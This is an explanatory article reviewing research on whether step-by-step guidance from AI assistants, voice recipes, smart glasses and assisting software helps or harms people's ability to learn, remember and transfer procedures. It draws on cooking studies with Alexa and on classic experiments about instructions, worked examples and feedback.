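# Do AI assistants that make procedures easy to follow weaken people's ability to learn and remember them?

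## What is the worry about AI assistants that guide people through procedures?

A procedure is a sequence of steps for reaching a goal, such as a recipe, a bicycle brake repair or a method for solving a type of equation. People have long followed procedures from cookbooks, manuals and one another. AI assistants can now present one step at a time, answer questions about it and, in some cases, watch through a camera while the person works. The worry is that someone who can always get the next step this way has little need to remember it, and may end up unable to do the task alone.

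An early statement of the worry appears near the end of *Rewriting the Script* (Hwang, Oza and colleagues, 2023), a study of cooking. The researchers watched twelve people, most of them graduate students, cook a dish of their choice at home while Amazon's Alexa read the recipe aloud, usually from a small speaker without a screen. They filmed each session, interviewed the cook, and then had the cook mark up a printed copy of the recipe with changes that would have helped.

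### Alexa in the kitchen

Most of the trouble came from Alexa reading out, step by step, recipes that were written for the page. A cook reading a recipe can skim ahead, glance back at the ingredients or reread a line, which is hard to do when listening.

Some steps contained too much to remember. One step was to toss avocados with tomatoes, lemon juice, shallots, oil, salt and herbs, then move the mixture to a serving bowl. That put seven ingredients, two bowls and three actions in one spoken instruction. Cooks asked for a step to be repeated four times per session on average, in recipes that averaged eight steps, and these tended to be longer steps with more ingredients.

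Some steps also left out quantities. A recipe for chicken wings listed a tablespoon each of butter, garlic and ginger at the top, but the sixth step only said to melt the butter and add the other two, so the cook had to ask for the amounts. Seven of the eleven cooks with usable recordings had to ask for amounts at some point. One cook put all her onions into the pan, unaware that a later step needed some. The woman who baked the red velvet cake let it cool for about an hour, then asked for the next step and learned that she should have been making the buttercream while the cake cooled. Five of the eleven missed the last step of their recipe because they did not know there was another step.

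Alexa gave obviously unsuitable answers to two thirds of the 71 questions, by the researchers' count. When the cake baker asked how much vinegar she needed, Alexa read out a website's advice on how much vinegar to take before a meal.

Hwang and colleagues propose that an assistant should rewrite a recipe for listening instead of reciting it. They list eight kinds of change: summarising, signposting (telling cooks where they are and what is coming), splitting long steps, elaborating, volunteering help, reordering, redistributing details to where the cook needs them, and visualising, which can simply mean describing how the food should look.

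The worked example is a step from a recipe for Tuscan butter salmon. In the original recipe, the cook turns the heat down to medium, melts butter, stirs in garlic for a minute, adds cherry tomatoes with salt and pepper until they begin to burst, and then adds spinach until it begins to wilt. The amounts of butter, garlic and tomatoes appear only in the ingredients list, and the step doesn't mention that the garlic needs mincing before the butter melts. The rewritten version opens with a one-line overview and a warning about the heat. It then has the cook chop one and a half cups of tomatoes and mince three cloves of garlic before anything goes into the pan. The assistant gives the cooking instructions in short turns. It includes the three tablespoons of butter in the instruction that uses them, adds an estimate of five minutes for the tomatoes, and offers to set a timer.

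A cook might understandably prefer the rewritten recipe, but the rewriting also does some of the cook's work. With the printed recipe, the cook has to look up the garlic, notice that the chopping comes first and guess how long the tomatoes will take. Much of the disagreement about guided procedures is about whether such work is part of how people learn a dish or only slows them down.

### A claim with two sides

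Hwang and colleagues write that if assistants became fluent guides, people might fear for their ability to learn new procedures. They cite a 2011 review by Elsa Eiriksdottir and Richard Catrambone, who reported that concrete instructions that are easy to follow right away often carry over poorly to new tasks. Hwang and colleagues think such assistants may remove people's incentive to internalise procedures, while raising the baseline of what people can "learn at all".

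The lost incentive is that a person who can be talked through the salmon recipe on any evening has little reason to memorize it. The raised baseline is that someone who would never have tried the recipe from a page may manage it with an assistant, and perhaps learn it along the way. These can both be true because the effect depends on what the person would have done without the assistant. Someone who would have learned the dish from a book may lose something by having the assistant, but this doesn't apply to someone who would have ordered a pizza.

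The claim about the baseline is modest and quite likely true if "learn" means getting through the dish while the voice is on, but if it means being able to cook the dish afterwards, the claim is about memory and needs another kind of evidence.

The study contains no evidence of that kind for either side. Hwang and colleagues closely observed a dozen sessions, which suited their aim of finding what goes wrong when people follow spoken instructions. They did not measure learning. Nobody cooked the dish again from memory, and no comparison group worked from paper. The two-sided claim is an opinion in the paper's discussion, best read as a pair of hypotheses.

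### What assistants can do in 2026

In 2023, Alexa was too clumsy a guide for anyone to rely on heavily. Much of what Hwang and colleagues wanted is now on sale or close to it.

The most ordinary change is that users can ask follow-up questions. According to Amazon's *Alexa+ at your fingertips*, the new version of Alexa holds a natural conversation and keeps its context as the user moves between a browser, a phone and a kitchen device. All Amazon Prime members now get it free, according to Hively (2026), *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Recipe rewriting is also becoming a product. Next Reality's *New York Times Cooking on Meta Glasses* describes a mode that Meta previewed in September 2026, for release later that autumn, which breaks long recipe steps into short spoken cues that include the ingredients and measurements. Glasses with a display show each short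 step as a card. This is very nearly the same splitting and redistributing as in the salmon example.

Glasses with a camera also let an assistant see the task. Samsung and Google's first pair, in stores from 10 December 2026 and priced from $395, connects the wearer to Google's Gemini model, which answers questions about whatever is in view. It is less clear how often people will want this. In *Samsung and Google's Smart Glasses Are Meta's First Real Competition*, Pero (2026) says he has found such features somewhat useful for checking on his garden plants, but most of the time he is looking for reasons to use them.

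The Chinese appliance maker Robam has built glasses for cooking. According to the company's account, relayed by Xia Ying (夏莹, 2026) in *厨房新手的“AI烹饪伙伴”来了* ("The 'AI cooking companion' for kitchen novices is here"), the glasses recognise more than 1,200 ingredients, give a spoken prompt when the tomato pieces are too large or the oil is ready for the eggs, and turn down a connected stove without the cook touching it. Some schools in Hangzhou already use them in practical classes, where pupils follow the prompts from preparation to finished dish.

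Researchers are building similar guidance for other tasks. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Satori, a system that works out what the wearer is doing and lays step-by-step guidance over their view without being asked. However, *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) points out that a system with accurate components can still fail its user if its feedback arrives too late to be useful, as happened with the buttercream.

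Assistants can also carry out digital steps themselves. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can book reservations and order groceries. VisionClaw, another system in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, creates calendar events and controls devices based on what the wearer is looking at. A cook who follows spoken guidance still gets some practice, because she has to hold the knife and stir the pan herself. When an agent places the order or software turns down the stove, she does not perform that step and so gets no practice at it.

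### With help, without help, and later

Whether any of this harms learning depends on what "being able to cook the salmon" means, since the phrase covers several abilities. *Aided performance* is how well someone does a task while the instructions or the assistant are available. A cook who makes a good salmon while the assistant guides her has shown only good aided performance. *Unaided performance* is how well she does it without the assistant or the recipe, and it is the main test of learning.

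*Retention* is unaided performance of the same procedure after a delay of days, weeks or months, as when she makes the salmon from memory three weeks later. *Transfer* is unaided performance of a new task that needs the procedure to be changed or extended. If she replaces the spinach with kale, for example, she has to add it earlier because it takes longer to soften. She is more likely to think of this if she understood that the spinach went in last because it wilts quickly. Someone who had only memorised the order of the steps could pass the retention test but still add the kale too late.

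Writers on medicine use two words for the harm that people fear. *Deskilling* is losing a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together. For example, a woman who has cooked the salmon from memory for ten years is deskilled if she switches to the assistant and later forgets when to add the tomatoes. Her son, who has only ever made it with the glasses on and never learned to make it himself, is an example of never-skilling.

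*AI In Dental Education* associates never-skilling with students in training and deskilling with experienced clinicians. That is a fair rule of thumb, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that an experienced clinician may be close to a beginner with an unfamiliar kind of case.

Never-skilling is harder to notice. Tests before and after would reveal the mother's loss, but the son's score never drops, so researchers need to compare him with people who learned without the glasses. *AI as Teammate* (2026) similarly notes that assessments that assume earlier competence miss skills that medical trainees never learned. The paper also reports that there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees, so in medicine it remains an unproven risk.

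Berzin and Topol also use the term *mis-skilling* for acquiring a distorted skill from wrong output. In 2023, Alexa gave a cook advice that would have had this effect if she had remembered it. She was making a red velvet cake, which doesn't turn golden, but Alexa advised baking it until golden, at a temperature 25 degrees Fahrenheit above the one in her recipe.

### Why a good dish with help is not proof of learning

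Experiments on these questions usually compare the average scores of two groups. Because the experiments use different tests, researchers need a common unit to compare results. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If cooks average 77 points out of 100 with an SD of 16, and their scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them score between 61 and 93. The *effect size d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in SDs.

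In an invented experiment, one group cooks the salmon with an assistant and another from a printed recipe. The assistant group averages 85 and the recipe group 77, with an SD of 16 in each. Dividing the 8-point difference by the SD gives d = 0.5, so the average cook with an assistant did better than about 69% of those with the recipe. A week later, both groups cook from memory. The assistant group averages 54 and the recipe group 62, again with an SD of 16, so d = −0.5, which means the assistant improved people's cooking while they used it but reduced how well they could cook without it.

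People's scores with an assistant don't indicate how they would score without it, because the assistant contributes to the result. One cook may be building up an idea of the dish while another just follows the spoken instructions, and their plates can look the same. People who succeed with help may still be learning, but their success doesn't measure it. Even steady improvement over several evenings is ambiguous, since people also get better at using the assistant, which doesn't teach them to cook the dish. For example, one cook observed by Hwang and colleagues found that having Alexa repeat an instruction and then puzzling it out sometimes worked better than asking a direct question.

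Testing people without the assistant avoids this problem, provided their scores can be compared with their own scores beforehand or with those of similar people who learned another way. Four of the cooks in the Alexa study were already familiar with their recipe when they began. If they had made it well from memory the following week, nobody could have told without such a comparison how much of that they owed to Alexa.

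## Why do instructions that are easy to follow often fail to teach?

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists studied what makes a good manual by testing people after taking their instructions away. A manual should help readers complete a task now and leave them able to do it later, but these goals can conflict. The 2011 review by Eiriksdottir and Catrambone, which Hwang and colleagues cited in support of their concern, brings this research together.

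The review sorts instructions into three kinds. Steps list what to do, in order. Principles give the rules behind the task, such as how a machine works or why dough rises. Examples show how the task is done in one case, usually without explaining it. The review also distinguishes three goals a writer might have for the reader: doing the task well on the first attempt with the instructions at hand, doing the same task later without them (learning), and applying what they learned to a different task (transfer).

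Eiriksdottir and Catrambone conclude that helping people do a task the first time conflicts with helping them learn it. Detailed steps and examples that closely resemble the task help with the first attempt, while more general instructions, which leave the reader some problems to solve, help with learning and transfer. Their explanation is that learning from instructions takes effort and people usually choose the option that takes less. They think writers can avoid the conflict by combining kinds of instruction or gradually withdrawing help. The experiments they reviewed are mostly small, and their results are more mixed than this summary suggests.

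### What the follower does not practise

To make the salmon from memory, a cook has to remember that there is a next step, decide which action it is, and recognise when it is finished. A well-timed instruction spares her most of this. She doesn't have to recall the step or choose between actions, because she has just been told what to do. She can also do it correctly without knowing what it is for. She practises the action itself, so she is likely to remember a string of actions tied to the details of that evening, such as this pan, this setting and five minutes.

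A 1998 experiment by Vakil, Hoffman and Myzliek tested a situation similar to that of the cooks with Alexa. People who actively explored the materials of a task did it better than people who followed spoken step-by-step instructions, according to *Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks* (Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone, 2007).

A cake recipe illustrates how surface details cause trouble. Suppose one cook's recipe is to pour the batter into a round 20 cm tin and bake it at 180°C for 25 minutes. Another cook's recipe adds the principle that heat reaches the middle last, so deeper batter takes longer, and the cake is ready when the middle has set. Both cooks would probably bake much the same cake in the 20 cm tin.

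Now suppose each of them is in a friend's kitchen with only a tall 15 cm tin. Its base has a little over half the area, so the same batter stands almost 1.8 times as deep. A cook who remembers only the temperature and the time will take out a cake with a wet centre. A cook who remembers the principle can't work out the exact new baking time from it, but she expects the cake to need longer, starts testing the middle with a skewer after 25 minutes, and may turn the oven down so that the edges don't dry out.

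In this illustration, knowing the principle made no difference until the tin changed. Charles Judd found something similar early in the twentieth century, when he had people aim at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target isn't quite where it seems to be. One group heard an explanation of this and the other did not. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* reports that the explanation made no significant difference at first, but that the people who had heard it did considerably better when Judd changed the depth of the water. Testing only at the original depth would have missed this benefit.

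### An explanation that slows people down at first

In a 1990 experiment, Richard Catrambone gave people new to computers either general instructions for using a word processor or instructions written for specific tasks. Those given general instructions were slower on their first tasks, but they were better at applying what they had learned to new tasks and tended to do better in the long run, according to *The effects of examples and principles in instructions for computer software* (Catrambone, 1991).

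General instructions are slow to follow because readers have to work out how they apply to their own case. Catrambone and Wachman (1992), in *The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions*, tested whether an explanation or an example would help with that. In the study's word processor, users deleted text by putting the cursor at its start, choosing "delete" from a menu and typing the text's last character. The computer then highlighted everything up to the next occurrence of that character. Deleting "airplane" took one press of *e*, but "telephone" took three because it contains three *e*s. The instructions told everyone to keep typing the final character until the text was highlighted, which is confusing to someone who doesn't know that the computer is searching for that character.

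The 61 students worked in six groups of about ten. Half the groups read an explanation of the search. Some groups also saw an example, either "airplane" or "telephone". The first word to delete needed only one press, like "airplane" but unlike "telephone". Fifteen deletions later, the students had to delete "mysterious", where the first press of *s* highlights only "mys".

| Example | Explanation | Time for the first word (seconds) | Time for "mysterious" (seconds) |
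|---|---|---|---|
| "airplane" | no | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| "airplane" | yes | 75.9 | 8.7 |
| "telephone" | no | 60.6 | 10.2 |
| "telephone" | yes | 42.6 | 9.1 |
| none | no | 79.5 | 13.0 |
| none | yes | 31.0 | 9.8 |

The two "airplane" groups show the conflict most clearly. Students without the explanation copied the matching example and finished the first word in 31 seconds, but they were the slowest of all on "mysterious". Students with the explanation took more than twice as long on the first word but were the fastest on "mysterious". Catrambone and Wachman suggest that the first word took them longer because they were trying to reconcile an explanation of repeated presses with an example that needed only one. Across all six groups, the explanation shortened the time for "mysterious". If it had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

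The students who read the explanation and saw no example did well both times. The explanation helped them with the first word because it cleared up a confusing instruction. So an explanation doesn't always slow people down at the start.

The benefit was also short-lived. The groups did about equally well on most of the later tasks, because by then everyone had worked out the program's oddities. The experiment took place in one sitting, so it didn't test what the students would have remembered a week later. Catrambone and Wachman concede that they could have worded the confusing instruction better, which might have made the explanation matter less. The experiment supports the limited claim that knowing the reason for a step gives people a head start when the task first changes.

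### Knowing how the machine works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights, and tested them a week later. Participants learned ten procedures, two for when the panel worked normally and eight for various faults. All received the same training in the procedures, but half learned them by rote, while the other half first studied a diagram of what the panel supposedly controlled, the phaser guns of the starship Enterprise in *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship through an energy booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, and the user selected which accumulator powered the phasers.

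The people who had studied the diagram learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the rote group. A week later, without the diagram or any instructions, they got 79% of the trials right, compared with 71% for the rote group. They were also about three seconds faster at carrying out a procedure, which took the rote group 19 seconds.

The groups differed more on procedures that contained needless steps, which Kieras and Bovair had included deliberately. In four of the ten procedures, the panel's lights showed as soon as the power was on that the usual sequence would fail, but the training had people complete it anyway. After a week, the diagram group took a valid shortcut on 48% of the occasions when one existed, compared with 16% for the rote group. The rote group had learned what to do but had less basis for telling which steps mattered.

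The diagram helped with some faults but not others. When the secondary accumulator was dead, everyone in the diagram group correctly switched to the main one, compared with 63% of the rote group. When the phasers themselves were broken, only 11% of the diagram group and 21% of the rote group responded correctly. Most people tried the other accumulator, although a light showed that the first one was working. They seem to have merged several procedures into a single habit of trying the other accumulator, and knowing the diagram didn't prevent this.

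Learning the diagram also took 19 minutes but saved less than 13 minutes of training. It may not be worth learning for someone who will only use these ten procedures as taught.

In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten people to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the diagram reasoned from it. On their first attempt they needed 7.4 actions on average for a procedure that takes seven. Four of the five people without the diagram began with a procedure that takes only five actions, and they needed 26 on average. On the first fault, people without the diagram tried almost 47 actions and people with it about ten. By the last round both groups were equally efficient, so people could do without the explanation if they had time to experiment and mistakes were harmless, but mistakes with gas appliances or patients can cause harm.

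In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that knowledge about a device helps when people can infer the exact steps from it, but that the device's overall purpose and the general principles behind it are not important. This narrows the case for teaching principles. The chemistry of browning is a principle too, but teaching it to the cake cook wouldn't help her with the 15 cm tin.

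In *Training for Generalization*, Billman, Catrambone and colleagues examined whether people also need help connecting principles to steps. They trained and tested 27 aerospace engineering students in a single session of about four hours, using simulated equipment from the International Space Station, such as the system that removes carbon dioxide from the air. All the students received the same facts and practised the same procedures. Fourteen studied the software, procedures and equipment separately. The other 13 studied these topics interleaved, and also had to predict what would happen and find the lines of a procedure that matched a change marked on a diagram.

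The students then tried a series of new tasks. Five involved running procedures, the first much like the practice and the later ones less so. The connected training had a statistically reliable advantage on only one of the five. On another task, writing a new procedure for testing a valve, the median score was 15 with the connected training and 5 with the separate kind, but individual scores varied widely and the result only just passed the usual statistical threshold. The researchers describe the study as an exploratory search for patterns. It suggests that a learner can know both the steps and the theory and still fail to use the theory to adapt the steps.

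### Labels that say what steps are for

A manual can show the purpose of steps without explaining how the machine works. It can group them under *subgoal labels*, short headings that name what each group achieves. In the salmon recipe, "chop the tomatoes", "mince the garlic" and "measure the butter" could go under "Get everything ready before the pan is hot". A cook who changes the vegetables still needs to reach that subgoal, though the steps will change.

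Catrambone tested such labels in 1998 with worked solutions to probability problems. In several, the student multiplied and added numbers to find a total, which the rest of the solution used. A label marked those operations as a unit with a purpose. Students who had studied labelled solutions did better on new problems that required a different way of finding the total. Students without the labels were more likely to have memorised the multiplying and adding, and so had nothing to adapt when those operations no longer fitted. Billman and colleagues cite this work and a 2016 study by Margulieux and Catrambone as evidence that subgoals help people generalise. They grouped the steps in their own connected training in the same way.

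Labels help less when the task stays the same. One experiment in the next group of studies compared plain instructions for a video recorder with a fuller version that had a title above every few steps, such as "Setting Recording Time and Transmitting Selection". People who had used the titled version were no better at repeating the procedure from memory. The fuller version also changed other wording, so the experiment didn't test labels alone. Its result still fits Judd's, because the procedure hadn't changed.

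### One step at a time, or several

The comparisons so far have varied what instructions contain. Duggan and Payne (2001), in *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, kept the content the same and varied when people read it. Participants used a simulated video recorder for jobs such as setting the timer, each of which took 14 steps. In some jobs they read one step and carried it out before seeing the next. In others they read three or four steps at once, then carried them out from memory after the instructions disappeared. Right after each job they wrote down what they could recall of the instructions, then repeated the job without them.

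In the first experiment, 32 students learned some jobs by reading several steps at once and others by reading one step at a time. Reading several steps at once made training harder. Students took an average of 107 seconds to carry out the 14 steps, compared with 46 when they read one at a time, and made about three times as many mistakes. In the test without instructions, they did better on the jobs they had learned several steps at a time, finishing in 115 seconds and going wrong on 3.2 of the 14 steps, compared with 133 seconds and 4.0 steps for the other jobs. Total reading time was about the same for both methods, so extra study of the text cannot explain the difference.

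In the next experiment, with 80 students, the computer sometimes lit up the correct button, much as an assistant with a display can do now. When students had to find the button themselves, reading several steps at once again led to fewer mistakes in the test, an average of 3.6 rather than 4.3. This advantage disappeared when the computer showed them the button. Remembering a group of steps helped only if people also had to work out what each instruction meant on the device.

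Oddly, among the 40 students who knew that a test was coming, those who read single steps and clicked on the lit buttons did about as well as those who read several steps and found the buttons themselves. Duggan and Payne could not explain this. The 40 students who didn't expect a test showed the more regular pattern, and they are the better model for someone at home who just wants to record a programme.

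Students also recalled slightly more of the wording after reading single steps, but this didn't make them better at the job. Reciting instructions is evidently different from being able to carry them out, so an assistant that quizzed people on its own sentences could get a misleading result.

Forcing people to memorise four steps at a time would be irritating, and Duggan and Payne suspected that it would be too much for some. In their last experiment, 40 students could consult the full instructions whenever they liked. Half saw the instructions beside the recorder on the screen. The other half had to click one button to see the instructions and another to go back. The extra clicks changed how they worked. They looked at the instructions about eight times for the 14 steps and did three quarters of the steps in groups rather than one by one.

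The students who had to click took 207 seconds over the training, compared with 170 for the others. When they then worked without instructions, they finished in 88 seconds rather than 110 and made mistakes on 2.5 steps rather than 3.5. The 22-second difference is about 0.7 SD, which is substantial for a change this small. The training took 37 seconds longer, so the extra time would be made up the second time someone did the job from memory.

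This assumes that the advantage lasts, but Duggan and Payne tested people within minutes and gave each person only one run through each job. *Atomized or delayed execution?* (2019) points out that people learning a procedure in real life usually alternate between reading and doing, and need several repetitions. Studies often have them read everything first, or do the task only once. A person's fifth evening with an assistant might go quite differently from the first. The extra training time may also account for some of the gap, since nobody gave the step-by-step readers another minute to practise.

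The 2007 experiment by Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone did include a delayed test, and its results give less support to making people work things out for themselves. They asked 80 students to tie two decorative macramé knots. One group studied illustrated instructions for three and a half minutes before starting. Another spent the same time trying to tie the knot before seeing any instructions. A third could use the instructions while tying from the start, and the last had only pictures of the finished knot, partly unravelled. People who had the instructions from the start were generally faster. But when the students tied the knots again a week later, with only the pictures, there was no detectable difference between the groups.

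The students who had struggled at first gained no measurable advantage over those with instructions. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone suspect that the knots were too easy, since around nine in ten of those who came back tied them correctly. The groups were also small, and the times covered only people who had succeeded. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that easy instructions always do harm. If a procedure is simple enough to master in one attempt, it may not matter much how someone got through that attempt.

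### Which difficulties are worth having

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make practice harder and performance worse at the time, but improve what people can do later. Examples include spreading practice over several days and trying to recall something before looking it up. Duggan and Payne started from a 1992 paper in which Bjork and Richard Schmidt argued that doing better during training does not always lead to better retention.

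Such difficulties help because they make practice more like the later task. Someone who reads four steps and then does them has to work briefly from memory, as she will when the instructions are gone. If she is told each step in turn, she practises responding to prompts instead, which prepares her to do the task only while she has them.

Other kinds of difficulty are merely annoying. Duggan and Payne observe that making a manual unclear is unlikely to help anyone. When Alexa left out the amount of butter, the cook had to stop and ask, which gave her practice only in asking Alexa. The salmon recipe rewritten by Hwang and colleagues removes much of this kind of difficulty, with little loss. It is less clear whether a recipe should also tell the cook to mince the garlic before the butter melts. She will have to do that kind of planning with every new recipe, so she may benefit from practising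 it, but only if she realises in time that the garlic needs mincing.

People are unlikely to choose difficulties that would help them learn, because following one step at a time takes less effort and goes well. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone, citing Alexander Renkl, warn that step-by-step instructions may encourage passive imitation and give people the illusion that they have understood. A cook whose salmon comes out perfectly when she follows the steps has no reason to suspect that she couldn't repeat it without them.

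### When seeing every step teaches more

Beginners often learn complex tasks better by studying a *worked example*, a problem with every step of its solution written out, than by working everything out alone. John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed this with school algebra in 1985. Some students practised by solving equations, while others alternated between studying a worked solution and solving a similar equation. The students with worked solutions finished the practice faster, and afterwards they solved similar equations faster and with fewer errors. They had no clear advantage on equations with a different structure.

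Sweller argues that a beginner who has to search for a solution must hold too much in mind: where she is, where she wants to get to, and which steps might help. That leaves little attention for noticing that this type of equation can always be solved by starting with the same step. She may find the answer without being able to say how. A worked example removes the search, so she can study the pattern.

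This finding is compatible with the video recorder experiments, which made a different comparison. Sweller and Cooper compared people who had seen a solution with people who had not. Duggan and Payne gave all their participants complete instructions and varied whether they had to remember any of them while acting. The algebra students who benefited from worked solutions also put each one aside and solved the next equation without it. Both sets of results are consistent with giving a full explanation and then having people try from memory, but neither supports prompting every action every time.

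Billman and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that learning from examples is often not enough for people to generalise. They report that comparing examples that look different on the surface helps, and that explaining the solution to themselves is particularly valuable for learners, especially those who already know something about the subject.

Worked examples can become less effective than problem solving as learners gain knowledge. In experiments reported in 2001 by Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues, trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. After more training, the apprentices who solved problems did better. Researchers call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Once people know the steps, reading them again takes attention and teaches them little, while solving a problem gives them practice in recalling and choosing the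 steps.

A similar reversal appears with explanatory prose. Duggan and Payne describe a 1996 study in which Danielle McNamara and colleagues wrote two versions of texts on subjects such as heart disease, one that spelled out the connections between ideas and one that left many of them for readers to infer. On questions that required inference or problem solving, readers who already knew the subject did better after the version with gaps. Readers who knew little did better with the connections spelled out, presumably because they couldn't fill the gaps. In the video recorder experiments, people with more experience with the machines also tended to benefit more from reading several steps at once, although Duggan and Payne call that evidence rather weak.

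People following instructions may also not want to learn. Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone contrast assembling a piece of furniture, which most people do once, with tying shoelaces, which a child needs to do every day. Detailed steps are the best instructions for the furniture. For software, Catrambone and Wachman similarly recommend specific steps if people will only ever do a few known tasks, and general instructions with principles if they will eventually face tasks the writer can't foresee.

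A cook also needs different instructions as she gains experience. For her first cake, she may need to see each stage and be told what a set middle looks like. By her fifth, she would probably learn more by reading the whole method and then baking without it, and by her tenth she might only want a reminder that a deeper tin takes longer. A printed recipe is the same each time. The 2011 review recommends fading for this reason, and an assistant that remembered her earlier cakes could in principle do it.

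## Do guided software, navigation and augmented reality leave people knowing less?

Long before AI assistants existed, software responded to what its users were doing. Programs blocked commands that wouldn't work, navigation systems announced turns as drivers reached them, and training devices corrected people's movements as they made them. Guides like these can prevent a mistake before the user realizes they could make one.

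### Software that blocks wrong moves

Most programs grey out commands that would currently do nothing. A word processor, for example, greys out "paste" until the user has copied something. This saves a pointless click, but the user never has to work out why the command is unavailable. Christof van Nimwegen of Utrecht University studied the consequences in experiments published between 2004 and 2009.

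The puzzle in the first experiment was to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another, using a dish that holds three. Blue balls may never outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in either box, unless there are no yellow ones there. Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2004), in *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*, had 30 people solve it nine times each, from various starting positions. For half of them, the arrows that controlled the balls and the dish turned grey whenever a move would break a rule. For the other half, every arrow looked usable, and an illegal move brought up an error message. Everyone could open a list of the rules at any time. The grey arrows didn't give away the solution, because some legal moves lead to dead ends.

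This guidance made no reliable difference to how quickly people solved the puzzle or how many steps they took. After about four rounds, both groups were solving it in the minimum number of steps. *The Over-Assisting Interface*, a second report on the experiment, breaks down the results of a test that everyone took afterwards. Seven questions showed positions from the puzzle and asked whether certain moves would help. The guided group scored 5.8 on these and the unguided group 6.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The eighth question asked for the rule about blue and yellow balls. All 15 unguided people chose the right answer, compared with nine of the 15 guided people.

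So six people had learned to solve the puzzle efficiently but couldn't pick out the rule that makes it difficult. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare this to how people sometimes remember a phone number only while dialling it. The finding rests on a single multiple-choice question.

Eight months later, 14 of the participants came back, seven from each group. This time nobody had grey arrows or a list of rules. Those who had originally worked without guidance took 432 seconds on average to solve the puzzle for the first time, and those who had originally been guided took 778. After that first success, both groups did equally well, including on a nearly identical puzzle about wolves and sheep. The last task was the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river, with three of each instead of five and the crossing in the opposite direction. They had eight minutes for it, according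 to *Can more help be worse?*, a third report on the experiment. The unguided group solved it 4.1 times on average and the guided group 1.4 times.

These differences are large but uncertain, because each group had only seven people. The difference in time on the first puzzle is statistically significant only if the researchers assume in advance which group will be faster. The guided group also had to get used to arrows that no longer warned them, while the others had practised with such arrows from the start. Some of the guided group's extra time may therefore have come from using an unfamiliar program rather than from forgetting the solution. Oddly, the groups differed on the missionaries but not on the wolves and sheep. Van Nimwegen and colleagues think that knowing the rules better matters more when a puzzle looks new, which would fit Judd's experiment with underwater targets, but they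 describe their work as a pilot study.

In *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2005) repeated their main comparison with 32 students, randomly assigned to groups. The students got no list of rules and were told to work out for themselves what was allowed. The guided and unguided groups again took about the same time and solved about the same number of puzzles. On three questions about the crucial rules, the guided students averaged 1.0 correct answers and the unguided students 1.95, a difference of more than one standard deviation. This is better evidence than the single question in the first experiment.

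The researchers had also told half of each group to plan carefully and the other half to work fast. Unguided students told to plan attempted about 82 illegal moves on the first set of puzzles, compared with 164 for those told to work fast, and took more direct routes to the solution. The instruction to plan did not affect how direct the guided students' routes were. A later paper, van Nimwegen and Burgos (2005), *Performance in a planning task*, suggests that the screen had captured their attention so fully that they forgot the instruction. If so, advising people to think for themselves may do little while the software is showing them what they can click.

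Van Nimwegen and Burgos then tried a more realistic task, scheduling conference speakers who needed rooms of a certain size, a projector or a longer slot. When a user clicked on a speaker, the guided version turned every suitable slot green. A green slot could still be a poor choice, since it might be the only one that suited another speaker. All 43 participants finished all five schedules, and total time didn't differ reliably between the two versions. Guided users started sooner, after 15 seconds rather than 20, but made more unnecessary moves, 4.3 compared with 2.5. The help stayed on throughout, so the experiment measured performance with help, not learning. However, people who could see the possible slots did less planning, which suggests why learning might suffer.

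Two further studies tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a new task. Usability Post's *The Dark Side Of Usability* (2011), a summary of van Nimwegen's research, describes a ferry-planning task that looked different from the conference task but worked in the same way. People who had planned the conference without green slots were quicker at it from the start and made far fewer unnecessary moves. In *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations* (van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp, 2009), people solved problems with one version of a program and then used the other version on a new task. Those who switched from the guided version to the unguided one did worst on the new task, while switching from unguided to guided had no effect on efficiency. It seems safer to learn a task without help first than to start with help and then lose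 it.

### Feedback on every attempt

In research on how people learn movements, Salmoni and colleagues published a more general theory about dependence on help in 1984, called the *guidance hypothesis*. It predicts that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice, but that people come to rely on it and, once it stops, do worse than people who received feedback less often.

Suppose a cook is learning to scoop out 200 grams of flour by eye. If a scale shows her the weight of every scoop, she can use the number to correct the next one and pay little attention to how full the scoop looks. If the scale shows the weight of only every other scoop, she has to judge the others by eye. According to the hypothesis, she will then be less accurate while practising but more accurate later, when she has no scale. The reasoning resembles Bjork's argument for desirable difficulties.

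In some experiments, guidance helps people during training but leaves them performing worse than others once it is removed. In *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, a study of brain chemistry and motor learning, people who saw feedback on a screen while moving did better in training than people who saw it after each attempt, but they did worse when the researchers removed the feedback.

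Other studies find the opposite. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned to coordinate the joints of one arm using sounds that reflected their movements. When the sounds were later removed, those who had heard them on every attempt reproduced the movement more accurately than those who had heard them on half the attempts. A balance experiment, *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, compared feedback on none, 33%, 67% and all of the attempts. Only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement. The researchers take this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but if less feedback were simply better, the 33% group should have improved too.

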